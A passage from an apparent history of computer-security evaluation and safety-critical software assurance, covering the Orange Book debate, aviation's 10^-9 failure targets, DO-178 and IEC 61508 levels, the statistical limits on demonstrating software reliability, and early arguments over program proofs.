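Honeywell's estimate that an A1 rating would add at most 5 percent to sales helps to separate these causes. B3 and A1 systems had the same functions, the same mandatory controls and similar export restrictions, so these cannot explain the low figure. Customers apparently placed little value on the proof itself. The estimate was one company's guess about one product, but Honeywell had sold an A1 system and had good reason to hope for a higher figure.

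The two retreats therefore had different causes. The drafters removed proof of code in 1983 because they did not know how to do it for a whole kernel. SCOMP and BLACKER had shown that design proof was possible, but manufacturers gave it up because it cost more than customers would pay.

### Abandoned or refuted?

Lipner credits the Orange Book with making manufacturers think about security and with setting a precedent for government evaluation that led to international cooperation. Most manufacturers added the C2 functions, though he thinks they might have done so anyway. But researchers and manufacturers also spent years on mandatory controls, formal models, excessive documentation and functions that nobody used, which he calls "blind alleys". He concludes that the negatives seem to outweigh the positives. The government was too small a customer to change how manufacturers built their products.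 Lipner had worked on security kernels from the beginning and was not a hostile outsider, but he had also cancelled one himself and had that decision to defend.

Schell (2001) drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that scientists had worked out how to build systems with verifiable protection, but that the profession lacked the "discipline, tenacity and will" to use them. On this view, customers and manufacturers had abandoned high assurance even though no one had shown that it did not work.

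Schaefer agreed with parts of both arguments. He still thought the seven classes were better than the more flexible international Common Criteria, which replaced them from 1999, and he complained that almost nothing on the market protected data as well as Multics once had. But he blamed his own side for much of the failure. There were too few experienced evaluators, and their slow, overcautious work had driven manufacturers away. During the long effort to make the Orange Book an official Defense Department standard, the Center had refused to reopen the text, and he had ended up defending criteria he knew were flawed.

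Lipner's strongest evidence concerns the market. He also reports that, from the late 1990s, vulnerability researchers showed that evaluated products resisted attack no better than unevaluated ones. This counts against evaluation as most manufacturers experienced it, but it is weak evidence about A1, because so few products had reached that class.

Schell's case is also short of evidence. At a conference in 2013, he said that a properly evaluated system should never need security patches, and gave BLACKER and Multics as examples. He and some NSA veterans described a Multics system at the agency that had run for 20 years without a security patch. Smith, who was on the same panel, had used Multics systems whose operators did fix them, and he noted that nobody had shown that the unpatched one stayed secure. It may have had no serious flaws, or nobody may have tried very hard to attack it.

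## 1960s–2024: Safety regulators tie failure rates to assurance levels

Aviation regulators knew that parts break, so they set limits on how often a dangerous failure could occur rather than asking for flawless aircraft. Engineers could calculate whether hardware met such a limit, but they had no comparable way to check software. Regulators therefore asked for more careful development of software whose failure would do more harm.

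### One in a billion

Early rules for aircraft systems required duplicate or standby systems "in a somewhat arbitrary fashion", according to Tye and Lloyd's *Is it Safe?* (1981), and set no failure rates. The FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982) describes how US regulators first applied a "single fault" criterion, then revised the rules in 1970 to cover combinations of faults as well, as systems became more complex and more critical.

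British regulators had introduced numbers in the 1960s, while they were certifying Concorde. In an appendix to its 2024 circular, the FAA traces how they arrived at the figure that aviation still uses:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, a rate of 10^-6 per hour.
2. Roughly a tenth of them resulted from the aircraft's systems. The regulators decided that systems in a new design should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million hours, or 10^-7 per hour.
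3. To check that total, someone would have had to analyse every hazard on the aircraft together, which was impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions, such as the loss of all flight controls, and gave each an equal share. The limit for each was 10^-7 ÷ 100, or 10^-9 per flight hour.

European regulators later acknowledged that they had assumed the number 100 "arbitrarily" (guidance quoted by Daniels, 2024, in the mailing-list discussion *Difference between software reliability and astrology*). If an aircraft instead had 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, its systems alone would cause an accident every million hours, as often as all causes together had before.

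In *Systematic Safety* (1982), Lloyd and Tye related the figure to the life of a fleet, in a passage Ladkin (2024) quoted in the same discussion. They wanted catastrophic system failures to happen "virtually never" in the life of all the aircraft of one type. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, takes about 33 years to fly ten million hours. If each of 100 catastrophic failure conditions had a probability of 10^-9 per flight hour, one catastrophe would be expected in that time.

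This calculation also assumes 100 conditions, so it does not independently confirm the first. It assumes a small fleet, but Boeing has delivered more than 11,000 737s. If 10,000 aircraft of one type each flew 3,000 hours a year, the same arithmetic would allow three catastrophes a year. Airliners do much better than that, so manufacturers must be keeping failure rates below the limits or designing aircraft with far fewer than 100 such conditions.

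The FAA has kept the figure because it considers the safety achieved in service acceptable. The FAA says the figure is not a goal for the accident rate, and that a calculated 10^-9 is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

### How the figure worked for hardware

No manufacturer could observe a pump for a billion hours. But they had records of how often ordinary parts failed, and could use them to calculate the chance of a rare combination of failures.

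Suppose an aircraft has a main hydraulic pump and a backup, and each fails on average once in a million hours. If both are working at the start of a one-hour flight, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail during the flight is

10^-6 × 10^-6 = 10^-12.

That is a thousand times better than the target. But suppose a broken backup goes unnoticed until mechanics test it, which they do every 1,000 flight hours. Just before a test, the chance that the backup has already failed is about 1,000 × 10^-6, or 10^-3. The chance of losing both pumps in the next hour is then 10^-3 × 10^-6, or 10^-9, which only just meets the target. If the mechanics tested the backup every 10,000 hours, the chance would be ten times the target.

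The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If both pumps share an electrical supply that fails once in ten million hours (10^-7 per hour), the aircraft will lose both pumps at least that often, however reliable the pumps are. In 1982 the FAA reported that mistakes about independence were the most common difficulty with the calculations it received. Some analysts had entered the same failure in two places and multiplied its probability by itself. *Common Cause Failures* (2008), the text of a training course by R.G.W. Cherry & Associates, states that shared causes are often the limiting factor in complex systems but are often overlooked.

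Regulators therefore supplemented probability calculations with a rule that no single failure should cause a catastrophe, almost regardless of how unlikely that failure was. The FAA wrote in 1988 that service experience, however extensive, "can never be enough", so a manufacturer could not avoid the rule by showing that a part had never failed in service.

They also left human error out of the calculations. The FAA considered it inappropriate to put a number on the chance that a pilot or mechanic would make a mistake. Instead, its test pilots judged whether a properly trained crew could deal with a failure in time. If the test pilots thought so, analysts could treat the dangerous condition as prevented.

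### Why software did not fit

Daniels and Tudor (2022) point out in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that software does not corrode, suffer fatigue or vary from one copy to the next. A programmer's mistake is present in every copy from the first day. Running the same program on two computers protects an aircraft if one computer breaks, but if both receive the input that triggers the mistake, both will fail. If that input arrives once in a million hours, the pair will fail that often, rather than once in 10^12 hours as it would if the two failed independently.

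A program's past success can also mislead. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fail on 29 February 2020, along with every other copy in use. They conclude that the usual statistical models give too much confidence in most software. They dispute the view of Ladkin and the statistician Bev Littlewood, who argue that software failures can still be treated as random because nobody knows when a program will receive an input that makes it fail. The leap-year example does not refute this, since a program can have a failure rate even if its faults don't change, but an engineer cannot look up that rate in a table of parts, as they could for a pump.

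Separate teams could write different programs for the same job, in the hope that the teams would make different mistakes. But in an experiment John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, such programs failed together substantially more often than expected. Regulators have disagreed about how far to pursue this approach. According to Daniels and Tudor, Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, said it would not rely solely on careful development to prevent a total loss of flight controls. It favoured such dissimilar software but did not insist on it, and in 2022 it was still trying to settle its differences with the FAA.

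In 1982 the FAA acknowledged that neither it nor the industry had found a valid way to calculate the probability of errors in specification or design. In 1988 it added that it was "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" left after testing. Both times, the FAA referred manufacturers to DO-178, a separate set of guidelines.

### Assurance levels in aviation

The Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics, now called RTCA, published DO-178 in 1982 and revised it as DO-178A in 1985. At that time developers graded an aircraft's functions as critical, essential or non-essential. In 1992, DO-178B replaced these three categories with five levels, from A to E. Safety analysts work out the worst condition a software failure could lead to, and the severity of that condition determines the level.

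The table below combines the limits in the FAA's 2024 circular with the counts of DO-178B objectives in Brosgol and Comar's paper *DO-178C* (2010). Some of these objectives require a check by someone independent of the developers.

| Worst effect of a failure | Limit for that condition, per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10^-9 | A | 66 | 25 |
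| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10^-7 | B | 65 | 14 |
| Major: significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10^-5 | C | 57 | 2 |
| Minor: slightly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew | 10^-3 | D | 28 | 2 |
| None | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

The testing objectives show how the levels differ. Suppose a program should raise the spoilers, wing panels that help an aircraft stop, if the left wheels are on the ground and the right wheels are on the ground.

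- At level C, tests must run every statement in the program. One test is enough here, with both sets of wheels on the ground.
- At level B, every decision must also come out both ways. The testers add a case in which the spoilers stay down.
- At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. This takes three tests: both sets on the ground, only the left, and only the right.

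The level A criterion is called modified condition/decision coverage. A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests to meet it. Testers have to derive the tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Rushby notes that this also has the benefit of forcing developers to write very detailed requirements and exposing code that no requirement calls for. But neither these tests nor the other objectives measure the program's failure rate.

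DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011, left the core of the guidelines largely unchanged. It has 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D, according to *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools. The guide also prints a failure rate beside each level, which readers could easily mistake for a property of the software. The committee that wrote DO-178C said that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software", so analysts must not use the level in their calculations as they would use a pump's failure rate.

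Gérard Ladier of Airbus defended this approach in 2003 by saying, "You can't deliver clean water in a dirty pipe". Rushby described it more critically in 2006, saying that since developers could not demonstrate how well they had done, "we'll show how hard we've tried".

### Integrity levels with numbers attached

Many other industries use IEC 61508, a general standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission for electronic safety systems. It has four safety integrity levels and, unlike DO-178C, defines them by failure rates. For a system that acts only when something goes wrong, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant, the measure is the chance of failure each time it has to act. For a system that works continuously, the measure is dangerous failures per hour.

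| Integrity level | Chance of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |
| 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |

A continuous function at level 4 must therefore average more than 100 million hours between failures. In a message that Daniels reproduces, Ladkin says there was no theoretical reason for choosing powers of ten. The standard took them from aviation, where they had apparently worked well for decades.

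For software, IEC 61508 also lists development and testing techniques and marks how strongly it recommends each one at each level. One of them, probabilistic testing, tries to measure a failure rate by running the program on a statistical sample of inputs. The standard highly recommends it for validation at level 4, but Daniels and Tudor report that the standard also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate very low rates. Most of the other techniques resemble the objectives of DO-178. They may well remove mistakes, but a developer who has used all of them still does not know whether the software fails less than once in 100 million hours, which is the requirement for the whole safety function.

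### Why should more care mean fewer failures?

Rushby asked of DO-178B why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate, and both schemes raise the same question. In the aviation table, the limit on the failure rate becomes 100 times stricter at each step from level D to level A. Developers must meet 29 more objectives to go from D to C and eight more to go from C to B. Going from B to A adds only one, the strictest kind of test coverage, along with independent checks on 11 more objectives. The counts are only a crude guide, since some objectives take far more work than others, but nobody derived a factor of 100 from any of these additions.

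When work on DO-178C began in 2005, critics urged the committee to change its approach. Martyn Thomas, of the software company Praxis, wrote that the link between how people develop a system and how it behaves was "simply too weak to justify any confidence" that following a standard would make it safe. He wanted developers to supply a mathematical argument about the finished system. Michael Holloway of NASA also preferred standards that required developers to argue explicitly for safety.

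The committee chose what Brosgol and Comar call "minor surgery", mainly because DO-178B worked. No software certified to level A had caused a death in commercial aviation. That record justified caution in changing the guidelines, but it did not explain how they worked.

### The safety record

Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. Software had also prevented many crashes. Disoriented pilots flying sound aircraft into the ground or a mountain had once caused half of all aviation deaths, but warning systems that depend on software had largely eliminated these accidents.

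But he also knew that software had been involved in one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents. The programs concerned had flown far fewer than a billion hours, so he thought recent flight software might fail about once in ten million hours, or more often. These failures make it hard to believe that software developed under DO-178B typically fails only once in a billion hours, although they do not show that manufacturers had missed the target for catastrophes, since none of them destroyed an aircraft.

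The objectives may not fully explain the good record either. Rushby pointed out that the industry investigates its accidents conscientiously, that airliners are much alike and change slowly, and that a few experienced companies wrote most of the software under close supervision from Boeing and Airbus. He worried that manufacturers had begun to outsource this work to companies without a tradition of safety, and to supervise them less.

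The sociologist John Downer reaches a similar conclusion about reliability calculations for whole aircraft. He argues that these calculations cannot work in principle, and that they work in practice for reasons highly specific to aviation. If he is right, another industry could adopt the same numbers and objectives without getting the same results.

### Correct software, wrong requirements

In 2022 Daniels and Tudor claimed, more narrowly than Rushby, that no airliner had been lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B had failed to implement its requirements correctly. By then there had been several accidents in which software correctly implemented unsafe requirements.

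In 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, partly because its spoilers and reverse thrust came on late. The software had to wait until the landing gear on both sides registered the aircraft's weight. A program with this rule would pass all three of the level A tests described above. In 2007 another A320 overran a runway in São Paulo. The requirements allowed reverse thrust only if both thrust levers were at idle or in reverse, and the pilot had pulled back only one.

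The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, killed 346 people. A function called MCAS moved the aircraft's horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS relied on only one sensor on each flight. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Daniels and Tudor conclude that the software implemented its requirements correctly, but the requirements led it to apply full nose-down trim after a sensor failure.

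The rule against single catastrophic failures might have prevented this if Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as catastrophic. It did not, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. The severity of a failure determines both its permitted rate and the level of the software, so misjudging the severity affects both. Moving the program up to level A would not have been enough by itself, because more thorough tests against the same requirements would have confirmed that it behaved as Boeing had specified.

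Whether Rushby's 2011 statement still holds therefore depends on what counts as a software error. If only programming mistakes count, the MAX crashes do not contradict it. But Rushby defined perfection relative to the requirements that developers should have written, and by that definition the MCAS software was imperfect.

In 2020, after the crashes, Congress passed a law to reform aircraft certification. As the law required, the FAA's 2024 circular emphasises that manufacturers should clearly document certain failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them. Manufacturers should also verify that pilots will notice each warning the safety analysis depends on and have a reasonable chance of acting in time. If pilots might not respond as expected, the manufacturer should consider how that would affect the aircraft and whether to change the system. The FAA still does not consider it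 feasible to calculate the probability that pilots will make a mistake.

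## From 1984: Why very low software failure rates could not be measured

Aviation regulators graded software by the care its developers took because nobody knew how to check its failure rate. In principle, a tester can measure that rate by running the program as its users would and counting the failures. But from the 1980s, statisticians and engineers found that a rate of one failure in a billion hours was far too low for such tests to confirm.

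### How long a test must last

Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, whatever has happened before. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt), which shrinks as the test goes on. After a long enough run without a failure, the tester can reject the idea that the rate is λ or higher, because a program that bad would probably have failed by then. Let α be the chance of being misled that the tester will accept. The test must last until e^(−λt) has fallen to α, which gives

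t = −ln(α) / λ.

For 99 percent confidence, α is 0.01 and −ln(α) is about 4.6. A claimed rate of 10^-4 failures per hour then requires 46,000 hours of testing without a failure. One computer would need just over five years, and 100 computers running copies of the software on different inputs would need 19 days. A claimed rate of 10^-9 requires 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years on one computer. Even 10,000 airliners in passenger service, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 150 years to accumulate that many hours.

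The same arithmetic applies to systems that act only when called on, with demands in place of hours. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) describes the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The original requirement was a failure probability of 10^-4 per demand. Experts weighed the evidence from development, testing and code analysis, and agreed that it supported only 10^-3. A second look at the rest of the plant showed that 10^-3 was enough. After the software was licensed, testers ran the roughly 46,000 demands needed to support a claim of 10^-4.

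Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini had reached a similar limit in 1993 by a Bayesian argument, which starts from an assessor's beliefs about the failure rate and updates them as the test proceeds. If the assessor initially considers every rate equally plausible, then after t0 hours without a failure, each rate λ is weighted by e^(−λt0). Averaging over those weights gives a chance of t0/(t0 + t) that the program survives another t hours. A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for another year. For the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight to be as low as 10^-9, the program would have to run without failing for about 10^10 hours, or 1.1 million years, beforehand.

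An assessor who was already very confident in the program could claim a lower failure rate after a short test, but the claim would rest mostly on that earlier confidence. Littlewood called the claims that feasible tests can support "fairly modest". By the formula, a five-year test supports a claimed failure rate of about 10^-4 per hour if it runs on one computer, and about 10^-5 if it runs on ten.

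### Conditions that real records rarely meet

Annex D in part 7 of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, applies this mathematics to existing software with a record of use. Each integrity level covers a tenfold range of failure rates, so published tables of the required failure-free hours can differ by a factor of ten. Level 4, for example, covers 10^-9 to 10^-8 dangerous failures per hour. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) use the weaker end of that range and calculate 460 million failure-free hours for 99 percent confidence, while the stricter end requires 4.6 billion.

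They wrote the paper because they thought the annex could mislead readers. In a mailing-list message titled *Paper on Software Reliability and the Urn Model*, Ladkin (2015) passed on reports of developers who took figures from the annex's table to assessors and expected approval, even when the software had gone through many versions.

The formula holds only if the chance of failure stays constant, somebody notices every failure, and future inputs have the same distribution as the recorded ones. Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a client with 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, more than twice what level 3 requires. An operating system's behaviour can depend on everything that has happened since it started up. The exact sequence of inputs from start-up to shut-down has probably never occurred twice, so the client cannot show that future sequences will be like past ones. Some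 programs also have a maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs triggers. An adversary who knew the combination could enter it on purpose. If the combination never occurred in the old use but sometimes occurs in the new one, the record contains no data on the failures that follow.

Software that returns to the same initial state after each demand, as many reactor protection systems do, comes much closer to meeting the conditions.

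Daniels and Tudor had called this kind of statistical modelling flawed, but Ladkin (2022) replied in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that their examples did not satisfy these conditions. For instance, the program that cannot handle 29 February does not have a constant chance of failure, so the formula does not apply to it. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but an assessor who did not know about the fault could easily have believed that the conditions held.

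### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

Programmers usually correct a fault when a test exposes it, then continue testing. Statisticians developed reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures to estimate the reliability of the latest version.

The gaps between failures lengthen ever more slowly as testing continues. In Littlewood's figures for a command and control system, a model estimated the average time to the next failure at 289 seconds after 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running time. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, the estimate was 1,054 seconds. It had grown less than fourfold, while the total running time had grown nearly twelvefold.

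In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM published data that help explain this. He sorted the faults in nine software products by how often each one would cause a failure. In every product, about a third of the faults would each appear only once in 5,000 years of running, while about 1 percent or fewer would each appear every 19 months. Adding up the frequency classes for the first product shows that the most common 2 percent of faults caused about two-thirds of the failures, while the rarest third caused less than 1 percent. Testers tend to find the common faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it prevents fewer failures.

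A fault that appears once in 5,000 years would hardly trouble one of IBM's customers, but its rate of about 2 × 10^-8 per hour is more than 20 times the limit for a catastrophic failure in an aircraft. One such fault in a flight-control program could put it over that limit, and a tester might run the program for centuries without seeing the fault.

Littlewood's more serious objection to using growth models for safety-critical software was that the last correction may have introduced a new fault, and the assessor cannot tell from the earlier history how bad that fault might be. A cautious assessor would treat the corrected program as a new one and restart the count of failure-free hours from zero.

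### Butler and Finelli's million years

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated what it would take for each available method to establish a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission. That is a rate of 10^-10 per hour, ten times stricter than aviation's usual limit.

They began with a life test, in which the tester runs a system until it fails. A system that just met the requirement would run for an average of 10^10 hours, or about 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With ten systems running side by side, the first failure would come after about 114,000 years on average, and with 10,000 systems, after about 114 years. A single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

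Next they tried a growth model on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. The first version of one program failed on 98 percent of its inputs, and the sixth on less than 0.1 percent. A line fitted to the logarithms of these figures implied that each correction divided the failure probability by about four. A system that receives ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in ten hours, so each input may have a failure probability of only

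10^-9 / 360,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10^-15.

According to the fitted line, programmers would reach that level after removing 23 bugs. But the 23rd would cause a failure only once in about 10^14 inputs. At ten inputs a second, finding that bug alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures also rest on an assumption no one could check, that a trend seen in very unreliable programs continues through another 11 powers of ten.

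The calculation gave a different result for slow systems. A system that receives few inputs during a mission can tolerate a higher failure probability on each one, and testers can feed it inputs much faster than it would receive them in use. Butler and Finelli assumed that each test took a tenth of a second.

| How often the system receives an input | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
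| Once a second | 114,000 years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 31.7 years |
| Once a day | 1.3 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

They thought the table was optimistic, because slow systems usually need longer to process each input, and the tester also has to check each answer. Engineers also can't choose to slow a system down. Digital flight controls need at least about ten inputs a second, which puts them in the top row.

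### Where measurement works

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers should measure failure rates where they can. Ashmore, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, had built an automatic tester for a control program already in service. It ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so a 32-core machine could run about 10,000 a second. Showing with 99 percent confidence that the failure probability is no more than 10^-6 per input takes 4.6 million tests without a failure, which that machine could run in less than eight minutes.

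Some programs are small enough to test completely. One that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no values has 2^27 possible inputs, about 134 million, and the same machine could try them all in under four hours. For a program that shuts down equipment in dangerous conditions, testers might cover every input that should trigger a shutdown, even if they could not cover all the others.

Ashmore wanted a failure rate for software because engineers otherwise put an arbitrary one into their calculations. Suppose a system fails if a program and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a third part fails. The backup's failure rate is 10^-2 and the third part's is 10^-5. If the engineers assume that software almost never fails and enter 10^-31 for the program, the third part seems to be the main problem. But if the evidence supports only 10^-2 for the program, then the program and its backup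 fail together at a rate of 10^-4, ten times as often as the third part, and the engineers would have been improving the wrong component.

The tests need realistic inputs and an independent way to tell right answers from wrong ones. They also cannot reveal errors in the requirements. For software that runs continuously, showing a failure rate of 10^-6 per hour would take 4.6 million hours of testing, which Ashmore thought was "stretching the bounds of plausibility".

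### Programs that fail together

Engineers reach 10^-9 for hardware by multiplying the failure rates of independent parts. Butler and Finelli showed what the same method would promise for software. Three teams write programs to one specification, and the system acts on the majority's answer, so it fails only when at least two versions are wrong at once. If each version has a 10^-6 chance of failing on a run, and they fail independently, the chance that two fail together is about

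3 × 10^-6 × 10^-6 = 3 × 10^-12.

At one run a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours if failures were independent. Otherwise, its failure rate could be anything from zero up to one failure in about 100 hours.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. Students wrote 27 versions of the same program, and each version had to pass a set of acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07 percent of the inputs. If two average versions failed independently, they would fail together on about one input in two million. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption with 99 percent confidence.

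Programmers who never meet can still make similar mistakes. Littlewood describes a subtler cause of shared failures, which is that some inputs are harder to handle correctly. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000, so independence predicts that two versions will fail together on one in a million. But when one version fails, the input must be hard, and the other version has a one in ten chance of failing on it too. The two therefore fail together on one input in 10,000, 100 times as often as predicted.

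Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp point out in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (2023) that the experiment's programmers were students, and that a 2006 study of more than 36,000 programs relied on hobbyists. Nobody knows how far the results apply to software that professionals write under aviation's guidelines. Knight and Leveson replied to early critics that they had tested whether versions fail independently, and had never concluded that extra versions were useless. In their own data, sets of three versions with majority voting were on average considerably more reliable than single versions, according to Burns and Littlewood in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* (2010).

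In a 1985 experiment, professional programmers wrote a naval command system with alternative routines to run when the main one gave an unacceptable answer. The alternatives dealt with 165 of 222 potential failures. This roughly fourfold improvement is useful, but far smaller than you would expect from multiplying small probabilities. The 2006 study also found that extra versions help less as the individual versions become more reliable, which is discouraging for aviation, where software must be very reliable.

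Butler and Finelli saw a difficulty in all such experiments that better programmers would not remove. Researchers can observe versions failing together only if they do so fairly often. Suppose each version fails at a rate of 10^-5 per hour and the system at 10^-7. A hundred-year test would probably show no joint failures, so the testers might assume that the versions fail independently and claim a system failure rate of 3 × 10^-10 per hour, over 300 times lower than the true rate. Although experiments can disprove independence for unreliable software, they cannot establish it at the failure rates aviation requires.

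Many systems run copies of one program, which offer even less protection. On 14 June 2020, the three primary flight-control computers on a China Airlines Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it touched down in Taipei. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. Ashmore and colleagues report that the software had been through more than 8.7 million flights without another failure of this type. At 99 percent confidence, even a perfect record over that many flights would support a claim of no better than one failure in about 1.9 million flights, so the long record did not rule out a fault of this kind.

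### The chance that software is perfect

Rushby's answer to the puzzle of why care should lower failure rates was that care makes it more likely that the software is perfect. The same idea can extend a claim beyond what tests alone support. At Sizewell B, a primary protection system with about 100,000 lines of code has a much simpler hard-wired backup. Nobody would believe that the primary system was perfect, but the backup might be. Suppose, pessimistically, that an imperfect backup fails every time the primary system does. If imperfection in the backup and failure of the primary system are independent, then

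P(both fail on a demand) ≤ P(primary fails) × P(backup is imperfect).

Littlewood gives an example in which the primary system fails once in 10,000 demands and the backup has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect. The pair then fails at most once in a million demands. Showing this by testing the pair directly would take 4.6 million demands without a failure.

This calculation needs a weaker assumption than the multiplication that Knight and Leveson had discredited. The same input can be hard for two versions, but whether the backup is perfect does not change from one input to the next. If the assessor knows how often the primary system fails, learning that the backup has a flaw does not help predict when the primary system will fail. Burns and Littlewood proved a similar limit for systems that run continuously, using a failure rate per hour in place of the primary system's failure probability.

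In practice the assessor has to estimate both numbers, and the same mistake could affect both estimates. Suppose the assessor thinks the requirements are equally likely to be good or bad. If they are good, the primary system's failure probability is 10^-5 and the backup's chance of imperfection is 10^-3. If they are bad, the figures are 10^-3 and 10^-1. Multiplying the two averages gives about 2.5 × 10^-5, but the correct figure is the average of the two products, 5 × 10^-5, which is about twice as high.

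Burns and Littlewood avoided this problem by considering only whether programs finish their work on time. They proposed measuring how long one program takes and analysing a simpler one mathematically. They argued that an error in one estimate should not affect the other, because the two methods share no assumptions. They put the chance that the analysed program is imperfect below one in 1,000, and concluded that the two programs together could reasonably achieve a failure rate below 10^-7 per hour.

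That chance of imperfection is still a judgement, and their own paper gives a cautionary example. In 1994 researchers published a supposedly proven method for analysing the timing of a network used in cars, and manufacturers applied it to at least 20 million cars. In 2007 others found a flaw that could make its results unsafe, although it turned out that the flaw would not have caused missed deadlines. But before 2007 an assessor would have had good reason to put the chance of such an error very low.

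Rushby used the formula in reverse to estimate what aviation's guidelines achieve. He estimated the failure rate at nearer 10^-7 than 10^-9, and the extensive testing of whole aircraft might by itself establish a rate of 10^-3. Dividing the first rate by the last gives a chance of imperfection of about one in 10,000. The chance would be about one in a billion if the failure rate were 10^-9 and imperfect software always failed.

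### Assuming the worst about everything else

An assessor may say that a program is probably perfect but have no idea how often it would fail if it were not. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the belief the assessor is willing to state and assumes the worst about the rest. Ladkin and Littlewood cite 2013 work in which Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo combined a program's operating record with evidence that it had no faults.

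Suppose the assessor gives the program a 90 percent chance of being perfect, and it then handles n demands without a failure. In the worst case, the other 10 percent all falls on a single failure probability, x. By Bayes's theorem, the chance of failure on the next demand is

0.1 × x × (1 − x)^n / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − x)^n).

A program with a large x would almost certainly have failed already, and one with a tiny x would hardly ever fail in future, so the worst value lies in between, close to 1/n. After 1,000 demands, the worst x is about 0.001, and the chance of failure on the next demand is at most about 4 × 10^-5. An assessor who initially considered every failure probability equally plausible would get about 10^-3, which is 25 times higher.

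Nearly all of this improvement comes from the initial 90 percent, and 1,000 successful demands do little to confirm it. The assessor needs another reason to believe the program is perfect, and the obvious candidate is a mathematical proof. But Littlewood pointed out that proofs can contain mistakes too, and that an assessor who relied on a mistaken proof would know nothing about how often the program failed.

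## 1979–2005: The dispute over what a proof of a program shows

A proof gives an assessor reason to think a program is perfect only if the assessor has good reason to believe the proof. From 1979, computer scientists and philosophers argued over whether anyone could have good reason to believe a proof of a real program, and several safety projects tested their arguments.

### Proofs that nobody would read

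In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that the advocates of verification had misunderstood mathematics. Mathematicians almost never write out a formal proof, in which each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. They write a shorter argument and show it to colleagues, who look for mistakes, restate it in their own terms and use the theorem in their own work. People come to believe a theorem because it survives this process.

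A written proof alone may not settle whether a theorem is true. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and eleven years passed before anyone found the fatal flaw. More recently, an American group and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a mistake in the other's. The evidence favoured the Americans only after a third group produced another proof of the American result.

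De Millo and his co-authors thought that no one would read a colleague's formal proof of a program for pleasure or borrow an idea from it, because such proofs are long but shallow. They imagined a programmer who gives an automatic verifier a 300-line program, gets back a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED", and can only take the result on faith.

De Millo and colleagues also argued that requirements start as somebody's informal wishes, so no formal proof can cover the step from those wishes to the specification. They added that real specifications are huge and keep changing. The payroll of the French National Railroad, for example, used more than 3,000 pay rates. Advocates of verification hoped to build the proof of a large system out of small proofs about its parts, but De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to expect this to work, or to expect that a proof would still hold after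 a change to even one line of the program.

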